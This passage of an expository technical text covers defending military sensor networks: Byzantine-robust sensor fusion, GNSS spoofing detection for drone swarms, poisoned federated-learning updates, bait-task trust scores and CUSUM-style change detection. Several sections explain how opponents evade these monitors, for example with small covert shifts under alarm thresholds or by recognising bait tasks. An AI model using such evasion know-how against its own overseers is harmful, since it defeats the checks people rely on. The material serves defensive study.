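Detectors may still be useful in war, because the experiments gave the attacker powers that an opponent in the valley may lack. The attacker could set each pixel or sound sample exactly, while someone with a loudspeaker beside the road has to contend with wind, echoes and an uncertain distance to the microphone. The opponent may also not know which detector the gateway runs. The carts in the valley imitate trucks, but nobody designed them to have low energy or a small Mahalanobis distance, so a detector might catch a new model of cart.

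Detectors can also make an attack harder. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated forced the attacker to distort handwritten digits almost twice as much (3.81 rather than 2.05), at which point people began to notice the changes. Detectors that look for repeated, similar queries can hinder attackers who don't have the model's weights and must experiment by querying it. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports tests in which an adaptive attack got past such a detector only by adding substantial noise. These detectors help only if the attacker has to query the defended model, and an opponent who has dug up a ground sensor and copied its model can experiment on the copy without being detected.

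Keeping a model's weights secret can protect it more than adding a detector. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments on digits, an attacker with the weights of an undefended network needed an average distortion of 2.05, while an attacker without them needed 5.1 to succeed 98% of the time. Adding one of the detectors raised these distortions only to 2.26 and 5.3. An army may therefore gain more by encrypting the model on its sensors and erasing it when someone opens the casing than by adding a detector of this kind. An opponent who can tolerate the larger distortion still succeeds.

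The gateway should also be cautious about trusting inputs that raise no alarm. Suppose ten of 10,000 inputs are deceptive, so a random input has a 0.1% chance of being deceptive. If the detector catches 95% of deceptions and raises false alarms on 5% of ordinary inputs, an input that raises no alarm has only a 0.005% chance of being deceptive. If an informed opponent has cut the detection rate to 3%, that chance is 0.102%, slightly higher than before the check. Against such an opponent, the absence of an alarm is no reason to trust a report, though an alarm is still a reason to look again.

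## Finding lying sensors and compromised devices

An opponent might replay sensor 7's recording of a truck from last week. To detect this, the gateway has to compare the report with other evidence, such as reports from neighbouring sensors, readings from a different kind of sensor, or how trucks move. Each comparison needs enough uncompromised sources able to observe the same event.

### Why s corrupted sensors require at least 2s + 1

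Suppose five sensors measure a vibration whose true value is 10. Three report 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1, and two that the opponent controls report 14. The mean is 11.6, which is further from the true value than any of the uncorrupted readings. The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, is 10.1. If the two corrupted sensors reported 1,000 instead, the mean would be 406 and the median would still be 10.1. But if the opponent also took over the sensor reporting 10.1 and made it report 14, the median would be 14.

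Suppose the opponent may control at most s sensors. With 2s sensors, half could report 10 and half could report 14. Either half may be the corrupted one, and the data are the same in both cases, so no calculation can identify it. With 2s + 1 sensors, at least s + 1 are honest. The median then always lies between the lowest and highest honest readings, because the opponent has too few sensors to push it past either. Five sensors can therefore tolerate two corrupted ones, and twenty can tolerate nine.

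Detecting a false value takes only s + 1 sensors, because at least one of them will report the true value, which will differ from the false one. If two sensors report 10 and 14, the gateway can detect that one is wrong but can't determine which.

Honest sensors rarely agree exactly, so a gateway has to accept small differences between readings, for example up to 0.2. If it looked for identical readings in the first example, it would choose 14, the only value that two sensors report. However, an opponent can falsify a reading by less than the accepted difference without standing out. The gateway also has to assume a value for s, because when three of five sensors report 14, their agreement does not show whether they are honest.

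Only sensors that could observe the event count towards the 2s + 1. If three of the valley's twenty sensors can hear a particular truck, the network tolerates one corrupted sensor for that truck, rather than the nine it could tolerate if all twenty heard it. *Label Hijacking in Track Consensus-Based Distributed Multi-Target Tracking* (2026) examines a network whose sensors cover partly separate areas and share the tracks of moving objects. The uncorrupted sensors have no information about the network's layout, so they cannot check whether a neighbour observed the track it reports, and they accept false tracks.

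### Sensors that follow a moving object

For a moving truck, the gateway has to work out position and speed from a series of readings. Control engineers call this problem secure state reconstruction. They describe the system by a list of numbers x, called its state, and two equations:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

The matrix A describes how the state changes from one moment to the next, C describes what each sensor measures, and y contains the sensors' reports. The false part of the reports, e, is zero for an uncorrupted sensor and can take any value for a corrupted one. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) assumes that the opponent controls the same sensors throughout, because capturing a sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state. Tampering with a sensor's radio link counts as corrupting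 the sensor.

They proved that the gateway can recover the state despite s corrupted sensors if, and only if, for every possible difference z between two states,

number of sensors whose readings z would change > 2s

The proof extends the argument about two equal halves. Suppose the truck could be in state 1 or state 2, and only 2s sensors would ever give different readings for the two. If the truck is in state 1, the opponent can make s of these sensors report what they would in state 2. If it is in state 2, the opponent can make the other s report what they would in state 1. The gateway receives the same data in both cases.

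Engineers usually state this condition as 2s-sparse observability, which means that if any 2s sensors are removed, the rest still determine the state. Suppose three sensors measure the position of a truck moving at constant speed, and two radars measure only its speed. If two possible states differ in speed, all five sensors would give different readings for them, because the positions also drift apart. If the states differ only in position, only the three position sensors would give different readings. Since 3 is more than 2 × 1 but less than 2 × 2, the network tolerates one corrupted sensor, although a count of five sensors suggests two.

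Without a limit on the number of corrupted sensors, adding sensors or watching for longer does not solve the problem, because each new reading may be false by another unknown amount. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey, makes this point and adds that reconstruction is impossible once the opponent controls more than half the sensors. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), on safety mechanisms for radio networks, warns that a safety guarantee that depends on this kind of condition fails abruptly. In the truck example, the guarantee holds fully with one corrupted sensor but not at all with two.

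### Why the search can take too long

The obvious way to find corrupted sensors is to leave out different sets of sensors until the readings from the rest agree. With 20 sensors, of which up to three are corrupted, there are 1,351 sets to try, few enough for a gateway to check. With 100 sensors, there are more than 17 trillion sets of ten, which is too many to try.

*On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021), partly funded by the Army Research Laboratory, shows that the problem is NP-hard. This means that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. The proof takes a problem already known to be NP-hard, finding the solution with the fewest non-zero entries to a set of linear equations, and translates any case of it into a sensor network observing a state that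 never changes. A fast method for finding the corrupted sensors would therefore also find that solution fast.

Many practical cases are easier. The matrix A splits the state's movement into independent parts, each with its own eigenvalue, a number that describes how that part grows, shrinks or oscillates. If at least 2s + 1 sensors can each reconstruct a part on their own, the gateway can compute that part from each sensor and take a majority vote. In the truck example, two successive readings from any one of the three position sensors give both position and speed, so a vote among the sensors tolerates one corrupted sensor. Mao and colleagues proved that for a large class of systems, including the truck, this quick method works whenever reconstruction is possible.

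Voting fails when no sensor can produce an answer on its own. Suppose ten trucks are parked with their engines running, and every microphone picks up a different mixture of all ten. The gateway can work out how loud each truck is only by combining readings from several microphones, so it has no separate answers to vote on. Even checking how many corrupted sensors such a network can tolerate is computationally hard.

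A common shortcut is to look for the explanation with the smallest total falsification instead of the fewest corrupted sensors. For five sensors measuring one quantity, this is the median of the readings, the x that minimises the sum of the distances |y − x|. Computers can solve the general version quickly, but it gives the right answer only if the sensors' arrangement meets further mathematical conditions.

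### Checking satellite positions against other evidence

A geophone can expose a decoy that fools a camera or a microphone. Similarly, a drone's inertial sensors can expose a false satellite position because they measure acceleration and rotation without relying on radio signals.

But inertial estimates drift. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration causes a position error of half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute. A threshold strict enough to catch a slow deception therefore also produces false alarms. The survey *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) describes a smartphone study whose method had a low false-alarm rate but was never tested on false satellite signals. According to the study, each phone model would probably need its own threshold.

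Drones in a swarm can also compare their reported positions with the distances they measure between each other by radio. This exposes a false position for one drone, but not a shift that affects all of them equally. If three drones fly in a line 30 metres apart and every reported position moves ten metres north, the distances between those positions stay the same. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, simulated such a shift and tested a published detector that relies on these comparisons. The detector flagged the shift 1.7% of the time, below its 5% false-alarm rate.

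A monitor that compared each drone's satellite position with its inertial prediction did much better. It detected the shift in all 20 runs at every speed tested, from 2 to 20 centimetres per second, but raised a false alarm in one of ten runs without an attack. The autopilot's built-in check raised no alarms.

To work out where it is after an alarm, the swarm needs some drones to have an independent reference, such as a camera that recognises landmarks. With such references, the other drones recovered their positions with a median error of 0.39 metres after a shift of about ten metres. But the references must not fail together. Introducing shared errors at a rate of 10% reduced detection from 100% to 17%.

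The raw signals contain evidence that the positions do not. A satellite is about 20,000 kilometres away, so its signal reaches a small swarm as an almost flat wave. A transmitter on or near the ground is much closer, and its wave is curved. A drone at distance q from the swarm's centre, measured across the signal's path, receives the signal from a transmitter at distance d later by the time it takes to travel about

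q² / (2d)

For q = 45 metres and d = 5 kilometres, the difference is 20 centimetres. In *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (Park and Yoo, 2026), 16 simulated drones used this difference to detect false signals in 13 to 60% of ten-second periods of straight flight. During a turn, with receivers that measured changes in distance very precisely, the drones detected them in every period. An earlier defence based on known distances between receivers detected at most 5%.

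An opponent can weaken the evidence by moving the transmitters away, but if the swarm is twice as wide, they must be four times as far away to have the same effect. Both swarm studies were entirely simulated, so they do not show how well the methods work despite reflections, damaged antennas or other problems of real flight.

### What happens when software combines the sensors

A network often uses sensor fusion, which combines camera, radar and other data in one model. Fusion does not automatically check one sensor's data against another's. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five fusion models on recorded driving data, two that detect objects and three that estimate distances. They altered either the camera pictures or the radar data and left the other unchanged. The table gives the change in detection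 accuracy or distance error for four of the five models.

| Model | Measure | Mild camera blur | Strong camera blur | 70% of radar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection accuracy | −20% | −25% | −3% |
| CRN | Detection accuracy | −14% | −25% | −3% |
| Cam&mmWave | Distance error | +251% | +412% | +3% |
| DORN | Distance error | +104% | +333% | +2% |

The blur in these columns imitates vertical camera shake. Errors were large even though the radar data were intact. The small effect of removing radar points offers only limited reassurance, because the models rely mainly on the camera. They first propose objects from the image, then discard radar points that do not fit. This protects them from false radar data, but it also limits how much a correct radar reading can make up for a bad image.

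Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating each sensor's reliability and giving unreliable sensors less weight. When camera and radar disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong, so they suggest comparing both with a prediction based on the preceding moments. If a truck was 80 metres away a tenth of a second ago and the camera now puts it at 30, the camera is more likely to be wrong than the radar. They have not tested this defence, and an opponent who changes the picture gradually could also corrupt the prediction.

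A deception aimed at both sensors is worse because it makes their readings agree. Khan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated matching false objects in camera images and in data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Across 400 recorded street scenes, the false objects deceived a fusion model 85.5% of the time. Khan inserted them directly into the data, so the figure does not show how often an attack with roadside equipment would succeed.

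Suppose the valley has microphones, geophones and cameras, and each kind is fooled by 10% of decoys. If their errors are independent, only 2.8% of decoys fool at least two of the three. But if 5% of decoys fool all three, no voting rule can bring the error below 5%. An opponent who builds a heavy, truck-shaped cart with a diesel engine is trying to raise that share. Engineers therefore have to measure how often different sensors fail on the same decoy, as well as how often each one fails.

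### Poisoned updates in federated learning

Corrupted devices can also damage the model that the others use. In federated learning, each device trains the shared model on its own recordings and returns the changed weights, which a server averages. The devices don't have to transmit their raw recordings, but this means the server cannot check them. A compromised device can train on false labels or make up its update.

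Suppose seven devices propose changes to one weight. Five honest devices send 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, while two compromised ones each send 5. The honest values average 0.92, but the average of all seven is 2.09. The median of all seven is 1.1. A server can use the median of the proposed changes to each weight, and this method tolerates compromised devices as long as they are a minority.

Krum, another robust method, compares whole updates instead of single weights. For n devices, of which at most f are compromised, the server computes for each update

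score = sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours

and keeps the update with the lowest score. Krum requires at least 2f + 3 devices. Here n = 7 and f = 2, so each update has three neighbours. The update of 1.0 scores 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09, the lowest of all, while each update of 5 scores 29.65. The server therefore uses 1.0.

Both methods limit the damage from extreme updates, but they are weaker against updates that look ordinary. If the two compromised devices send 1.2, the median is again 1.1 instead of the honest 1.0. Krum does worse and picks 1.2, because three identical updates have close neighbours. A small shift may do little harm in one round, and the honest devices will partly correct it in the next, but the opponent can repeat it. Simple attacks can also do damage, as the flipped labels did in the case study by Chuprov and colleagues.

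Suppose instead that the two updates of 5 are honest and come from the only two sensors beside a paved stretch of road, where trucks sound and vibrate differently. The median and Krum still ignore the two updates because the numbers are the same, so the shared model never learns how trucks sound and vibrate on pavement. Such differences are common in the field. *On the Efficiency and Robustness of Vibration-based Foundation Models for IoT Sensing* (2024) uses recordings from microphones and vibration sensors on pavement, gravel, dirt and rooftops, in quiet and windy conditions.

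The server could compare each device only with others on similar ground, but smaller groups offer less protection. A group of twenty sensors can tolerate nine compromised ones. If the server divides them into five groups of four, each group can tolerate only one, so an opponent can corrupt a group's model by compromising two sensors. Testing each update on trusted recordings would help distinguish the effects of unusual terrain from sabotage, but the army would need recordings from every kind of terrain, including places it has not yet reached.

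### Zone-adaptive intrusion detection

Pasdar and colleagues apply federated learning to intrusion detection, the search for attacks in the network's own data traffic. Their Zone-Adaptive Intrusion Detection (ZAID) method divides a battlefield into zones, each with a gateway. All zones start with the same classifier. Each zone trains a few small added modules, called adapters, on its own traffic and sends the adapters' weights to a server, which averages them. The gateways use statistics about the traffic rather than its contents, so the method can work on encrypted messages.

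A third component is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress normal traffic and rebuild it. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar traffic badly, so a large error suggests an attack. In the most accurate version on the main dataset, the gateway adds the three outputs with different weights:

score = 1 × autoencoder + 1.5 × shared classifier + 1.5 × adapted classifier

and flags an attack if the score is at least 2.5. Outputs of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, for example, give 0.4 + 1.2 + 1.35 = 2.95, which is an attack.

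The main dataset, ToN_IoT, contains traffic from civilian connected devices. The researchers left three kinds of attack out of the original training. Two overload a service, and the third intercepts messages between two parties. They then added these attacks to the traffic of four simulated zones and ran five rounds of averaging. They also tried a version adapted to UNSW-NB15, a dataset of office-style network traffic.

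| Version | ToN_IoT accuracy | ToN_IoT recall | UNSW-NB15 accuracy | UNSW-NB15 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder alone | 64.3% | 36.3% | 62.5% | 35.8% |
| Shared classifier alone | 81.8% | 86.1% | 62.0% | 35.3% |
| Adapted classifier alone | 82.3% | 66.2% | 71.6% | 62.8% |
| Weighted combination | 83.2% | 67.9% | 65.1% | 42.8% |

On ToN_IoT, the combination was less than one percentage point more accurate than the adapted classifier alone. The combination missed almost a third of the attacks, while the shared classifier missed about a seventh. But 98% of the combination's alarms were real, compared with 81% for the shared classifier. On the second dataset, the combination did clearly worse than the adapted classifier.

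Pasdar and colleagues present 83.2% as accuracy on unseen attack traffic, but the withheld attacks make up only 108 of the records in the four zones, less than 0.1%. Missing all of them would lower the accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the figure gives almost no information about detecting new kinds of attack. The 108 records are also too few to explain why the shared classifier's accuracy fell from 97.3% in the original test to 81.8% in the zones.

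The zones are also nearly identical. Each has about 22,000 records of normal traffic and 18,000 of cross-site scripting, an attack on web pages that accounts for about four fifths of all the attacks. The adapters are meant to help the method cope with differences between zones, which this experiment barely tests. The researchers simulated the delays of a satellite link, but the data include no jamming, mission changes or captured gateways.

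ZAID has no protection against a captured gateway because the server uses a plain average. The zones also label some traffic with the system's own predictions, which gives an opponent another way to poison the model as it adapts.

### Testing teammates with bait tasks

A network can check for compromised members by setting tasks with known answers, without waiting for one member to contradict the others. In *DASH*, a study with co-authors from the Army Research Laboratory, Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025) simulated a surveillance team made up of ground vehicles, an AI system that classifies their pictures, and a human analyst. A command centre mixes bait tasks with real ones. It may send a vehicle to photograph an object that the centre has placed, or show the analyst a picture that others have already identified.

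The command centre also keeps a trust score for each member:

trust = (tasks that matched the consensus + 10) / (all tasks + 10) × e^(−0.001t)

The last factor slowly lowers the score over time t. If the score drops below 0.3, the member receives a bait task. If the member passes, its trust returns to 1; otherwise, the command centre reinstalls the vehicle's software, retrains the AI system or replaces the analyst.

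In the simulations, an attempted attack succeeded 30% of the time against a vehicle, 10% against the AI system and 5% against the analyst. The researchers ran 100 simulations for each of four versions of the team, using small photographs from CIFAR-10 as the surveillance pictures. With attacks at a moderate rate and members at their most vulnerable, the team with bait tasks completed over 80% of its missions. A team with the same shared information and trust scores but no bait completed about 60%, and a team with none of these defences completed about 10%.

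The benefit at the highest attack rate is less certain, because the paper gives the success rate as about 80%, 70% and 60% in different places. All three are far above the undefended team's rate of less than 10%. According to the paper, the defence raised operating costs by 20 to 30%.

The trust formula reacts slowly when a member is compromised after a period of good behaviour. A vehicle that has done 50 tasks correctly would have to get more than 100 wrong before its score fell below 0.3, although the command centre can also set bait tasks at other times. The scheme also depends on a command centre that the opponent cannot corrupt and on bait tasks that look like real ones. A compromised member that recognises a bait task can do it correctly and regain full trust.

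To test sensor 7 in the valley, the army could drive one of its own trucks past it at a time known only to headquarters. If the sensor is replaying last week's recording, it will probably miss the truck or report it at the wrong moment. But an opponent who controls the sensor and can see the road can let that report through, then suppress the report of the next vehicle of their own.

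## Deciding that conditions have changed

Rain that softens the valley floor may weaken every vibration slightly without making any single reading unusual enough to trigger a detector that checks one input at a time. The gateway can detect such a change only by adding up evidence from many readings. Statisticians call this change detection. The aim is to recognize that the source of a data stream has changed as quickly as a chosen false-alarm rate allows.

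### Why a run of readings counts for more than one

Let x be how far a geophone reading falls below its usual average, in standard deviations, so that x averages 0 in normal conditions. Suppose rain would raise the average of x to 1 and leave the spread unchanged. If the readings follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, f₀ before the change and f₁ after it, then

f₁(x) / f₀(x) = exp(x − 0.5)

This likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the reading is after the change than before it. For x = 2 it is 4.5, which is weak evidence of a change. If the chance of a change was 1 in 10,000 before the reading, it is about 4.5 in 10,000 afterward. Even when nothing has changed, one reading in 44 is at least this low.

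If 28 readings all have x = 1, each is unremarkable on its own, since 16% of normal readings are at least that low, and each has a ratio of only 1.65. But the ratios of independent readings multiply, so their combined ratio is about 1.2 million.

The multiplication overstates the evidence if the readings depend on each other. If one gust of wind disturbs ten successive readings, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a survey that the IoBT alliance partly funded, describes versions of the method that account for this by scoring each reading against a prediction based on the earlier ones.

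### The CUSUM procedure

The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which dates from 1954. It uses logarithms, so the evidence adds up instead of multiplying. For each new reading, the gateway

1. computes the score ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), which is x − 0.5 in this example,
2. adds the score to a running total W,
3. resets W to 0 if it is negative,
4. raises an alarm if W has reached a threshold h.

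| Reading x | Score | Total W |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| −1.2 | −1.7 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.8 |

The score averages −0.5 before the change and +0.5 after it. Without the reset, 1,000 normal readings would bring the total to about −500, and the total would need another 1,000 readings after the change just to get back to zero.

To keep false alarms to at most one per million readings on average, engineers set h = ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8. The average delay is then roughly

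delay ≈ h / D

where D is the average score after the change. D is the relative entropy between the two distributions, here in natural logarithms, and for a shift of δ standard deviations it equals δ²/2. A shift of 1 gives D = 0.5 and a delay of about 28 readings. A shift of 0.2 gives D = 0.02 and a delay of about 690. When the false-alarm limit is strict, no other procedure has a much shorter worst-case average delay.

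The table compares CUSUM with an alarm that looks at each reading on its own and has the same false-alarm rate.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Delay with CUSUM | Delay with single readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 11,500 |
| 0.5 | 110 | 95,000 |
| 0.2 | 690 | 380,000 |

The single-reading alarm has the best chance of catching a change on the very first changed reading, so it still suits sudden, large changes.

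A lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. In a simulation by Xie and colleagues, the average moved by 0.1 standard deviations after 500 readings, too little to see in a plot of the data. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the change 60 readings after it occurred, while a threshold of 1 would have caused a false alarm at reading 112. Tightening the limit on false alarms from one per million readings to one per billion raises the delay for a one-standard-deviation shift only from 28 readings to about 41.

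These delays also apply only if the gateway scores readings for the size of shift that occurs. If it scores them for a shift of 1 and the true shift is 0.2, the score averages 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 even after the change. The total keeps falling back to 0, and the alarm may take an extremely long time to sound. The gateway can avoid this by keeping separate totals for several shifts, such as 0.2, 0.5 and 1, although each extra total adds some false alarms.

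### How slow changes buy time

If a geophone reports once a second, 28 readings take about half a minute and 690 take eleven and a half minutes. If the gateway instead monitors one number per vehicle and 50 vehicles pass each day, the delays are about half a day and two weeks. An opponent who makes a change a fifth as large therefore has about 25 times as long before the alarm.

The smaller shift does less harm per reading, but it may do more in total. If harm per reading is proportional to the shift, a shift of 1 does 28 units of harm over the 28 readings before the alarm, while a shift of 0.2 does 138 units over 690 readings.

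*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) examines an opponent who knows the detector's false-alarm limit and keeps the change correspondingly small. CUSUM's detection delay then grows in proportion to the average time between false alarms instead of its logarithm. If the defender makes false alarms 1,000 times rarer, this opponent goes undetected for roughly 1,000 times as long, whereas the delay for an ordinary change would grow by about half. This happens even though the analysis favours the defender by assuming the detector is given the exact distributions of the data before and after the change.

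Lowering the threshold only partly solves the problem of false alarms. Even at a rate of one per million readings, a geophone that reports each second would produce a false alarm every 12 days, and twenty of them would together produce one every 14 hours.

### What to monitor without labels

If the gateway had true labels, it could detect changes by running CUSUM on its own errors. In the field it doesn't have those labels, so it has to monitor a substitute for its errors, and each substitute misses some changes.

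The system can monitor its inputs, for example by measuring how far they are from the training recordings. This catches many kinds of change, including harmless ones such as birdsong in spring. The model's average confidence is a more direct sign of its accuracy, but a model can be confidently wrong. D3M, the method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), monitors disagreement between models and, under certain assumptions, provably avoids raising an alarm when a shift leaves the model no worse. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) has the same aim and tests whether the distribution of the model's errors has changed, with a controlled false-alarm rate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) gives an alarm when the model's expected loss goes too far above its normal level.

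Monitoring geophone data cannot reveal a decoy that shakes the ground exactly like a truck. Detecting one requires other evidence, such as a camera picture.

The gateway can also monitor prediction error, the difference between the reading it predicted and the one it received. This needs no labels, because the gateway can check each prediction against the next reading.

### Model-centred assurance

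Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, base their design on prediction error. The system keeps a model of the world, such as a map with the position, speed and type of each vehicle, and uses it to predict what each sensor will report. A small error means the world is developing as expected, and the system slightly corrects its model. The system passes a large error, which they call surprise, to a slower level that reasons with background knowledge.

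In one example, a self-driving car approaches a van with a bicycle painted on its rear doors. As the car gets closer, its camera software starts to report a bicycle. The world model predicted a van, so the error is large. The slower level keeps the label "van" because bicycles are not allowed on this motorway.

Without such a model, a system can discard what it has already worked out whenever it changes a label. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian more than five seconds after its sensors first detected her. The software kept changing its label for her, from vehicle to bicycle to something else. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, so it never worked out where she was going.

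The slower level can respond to surprise by adjusting the sensors, the model or the system's own situation, for example by moving a car out of sunlight that is dazzling its camera. If only one sensor or one group of similar sensors has a large error, the system should suspect the sensor and rely on the others for a while. If many different sensors have large errors, the world has probably changed, and the system should revise its model. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* adds that an unexpected output from a machine learning component may well be an error, whereas one from a conventional sensor with a long service record is a better reason to revise the model.

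Small prediction errors do not prove that the model is right. A system that cannot detect red cars predicts a road without them, and its error stays small until it hits one. Similarly, a network in the valley that cannot detect the sound of electric vehicles would predict silence and register no error when one passed. Jha and colleagues propose finding such blind spots in simulation before deployment, but this works only for those that the simulation includes. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) similarly argues that better calibration of confidence cannot reveal a hazard that the model has no way to represent. Surprise may also be too narrow a trigger for closer checking. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022) argues that ambiguous and novel inputs should prompt it too.

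The 2020 paper is conceptual, with no mathematics or case study. Jha later reported results for TrinityAI, an architecture based on the same idea, in which disagreement between layers indicates a problem. When objects were 50% hidden, it identified 93% of them correctly, compared with 79% for an ordinary network. For bicycles, the figures were 31% and 2%. These results show that prediction helps to recognise half-hidden objects, but they do not measure how quickly the system notices a change in conditions.

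### Has the model itself changed?

After an alarm, the gateway may collect a new batch of labelled recordings and need to check whether the old model is still a good starting point. *Model change detection with application to machine learning* (Bu, Lu and Veeravalli, 2018), which received funding from the Army Research Laboratory, presents a test for this. The test ignores changes smaller than a tolerance ρ that the user chooses.

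The test fits the same type of model to the old batch and to the new one, then measures the distance between the two sets of weights:

declare a change if ‖θ_new − θ_old‖ ≥ η

Suppose the old weights are (0.8, 0.3) and the new ones are (0.5, 0.7). The differences are −0.3 and 0.4, so the distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. This looks like a significant change if the tolerance ρ is 0.3, but small batches produce different weights by chance even when nothing has changed. The threshold η must therefore allow for both ρ and this sampling error. The test detects a change if η is 0.45, but not if the batches are so small that η must be 0.6.

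In simulations with ten weights and 40 samples per batch, the test performed almost as well as a standard one that is much harder to compute. But the mathematics assumes a simple model with a single best set of weights, and deep networks may not fit that assumption, because two of them can have very different weights and give nearly the same answers. *Score-Based Change Detection for Gradient-Based Learning Machines* (Liu, Salmon and Harchaoui, 2021) presents a test for a wider class of models, whose false-alarm rate the user can set.

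### Disturbances that move or grow

A disturbance that moves down the valley may affect each sensor only briefly. A separate CUSUM total for each sensor would start to rise, then fall back to zero when the disturbance moved on. Rovatsos, Moustakides and Veeravalli (2020), in *Quickest Detection of Moving Anomalies in Sensor Networks*, instead keep one total for the whole network. If the disturbance affects one sensor at a time, the gateway averages the likelihood ratios of all L sensors at each moment and adds the logarithm to the total:

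score = ln[(1/L) × sum of f₁(x)/f₀(x) over all sensors]

Suppose one of five identical sensors reads x = 2 and the others read 0. The ratio is 4.48 for the first sensor and 0.61 for each of the others. The average is 1.38, so the score is +0.32. In a network of twenty, with one sensor reading 2 and nineteen reading 0, the average is 0.80 and the score is −0.22. The other sensors' noise outweighs the evidence, which is why larger networks took longer to detect the disturbance in the simulations.

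For identical sensors, this procedure has the shortest possible average delay along the disturbance's worst path. Equal weights work badly if some sensors are less sensitive. In a simulated network of twenty sensors with three levels of sensitivity, equal weights gave an average score of only about 0.003 when the disturbance stayed at the least sensitive sensors. The best weights raised it to 0.036. With a threshold of 13.8, this reduces the delay from roughly 4,600 readings to roughly 380.

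*Quickest Detection of Growing Dynamic Anomalies in Networks* (Rovatsos, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to disturbances that affect more and more sensors as they move. The procedure's detection delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become rarer. In a network of six sensors, it performed almost as well when the researchers gave it the wrong initial and final sizes of the disturbance, but they expect a larger loss in bigger networks.

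Both methods require known distributions before and after the change, and both require every sensor to report to one place at every step, which uses scarce bandwidth. They also assume no sensor has been compromised. A single compromised sensor that reports extreme values could set off the network-wide alarm within a few readings. The 2020 paper leaves attacks by opponents to future work.

### Conformal martingales

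An army rarely knows what the data will look like after a change. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses a method that doesn't require knowing the distribution of the data before or after the change. It starts from the conformal p-value described earlier, which compares how strange a new recording is with how strange earlier ones were. As long as conditions stay the same, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, regardless of how the data are distributed.

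The gateway bets against this even spread with imaginary money. It starts with a capital of 1 and, if it bets on small values, multiplies its capital after each recording by

1 + (0.5 − p)

A strange recording with p = 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4, and an ordinary one with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the values are evenly spread, the factor averages exactly 1, so the gateway cannot expect to win. Mathematicians call such a fair game a martingale. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever getting rich by luck:

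P(capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

If the alarm is raised when the capital reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the gateway runs. Each bet multiplies the capital by at most 1.5, so raising the alarm takes at least twelve bets, even with the strangest recordings.

Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wine, then switched to red. When they bet on the errors of a small neural network, the median delay in detecting the switch was 55 wines, but this method requires the true quality scores. Betting on each wine's distance from the nearest training example required no scores and reduced the delay to 29 wines. But this method also raises alarms for changes that do not hurt the predictions.

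The capital shrinks while conditions stay the same, so when a change follows a long quiet period, the capital must first recover those losses. The method also compares each recording with all earlier ones, including those made after the change. In some of the wine tests, red wine eventually stopped looking unusual and the capital stopped growing. An opponent who sends empty carts every night could have the same effect if the alarm does not sound early enough.

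A conformal version of CUSUM reduces the first problem by comparing the capital with its lowest past value. Its guarantee is weaker because it limits how often false alarms occur on average, rather than the chance of ever having one. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) showed in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the original method can still have a delay proportional to the length of the quiet period. For the CUSUM version, the delay can grow with the square root of the average time between false alarms.

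Their solution is to start a new bet at every reading, so that one always begins right after the change. If the bets share a total starting capital of 1, the limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm still holds. If each bet starts with 1, the limit on the average frequency of false alarms holds. The chance of a false alarm within the first m readings is then at most m/γ, where γ is the guaranteed average number of readings before a false alarm. For γ = 1,000,000, that is at most 1% in the first 10,000 readings.

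With this second guarantee, the detection delay approaches ln γ / D, the same as for a CUSUM given both distributions in advance. In a simulation with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations and a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, the new method detected the latest change tested about 350 times faster than the original. These results apply to changes that follow a long normal period, which gives the method time to learn what normal readings look like. They also require independent readings. If the valley cools every evening, the data are not exchangeable even under normal conditions, and the guarantee does not apply.

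### Telling weather from deception

Rain and tampering can produce the same geophone readings, and therefore the same alarm. To tell them apart, the gateway needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other.

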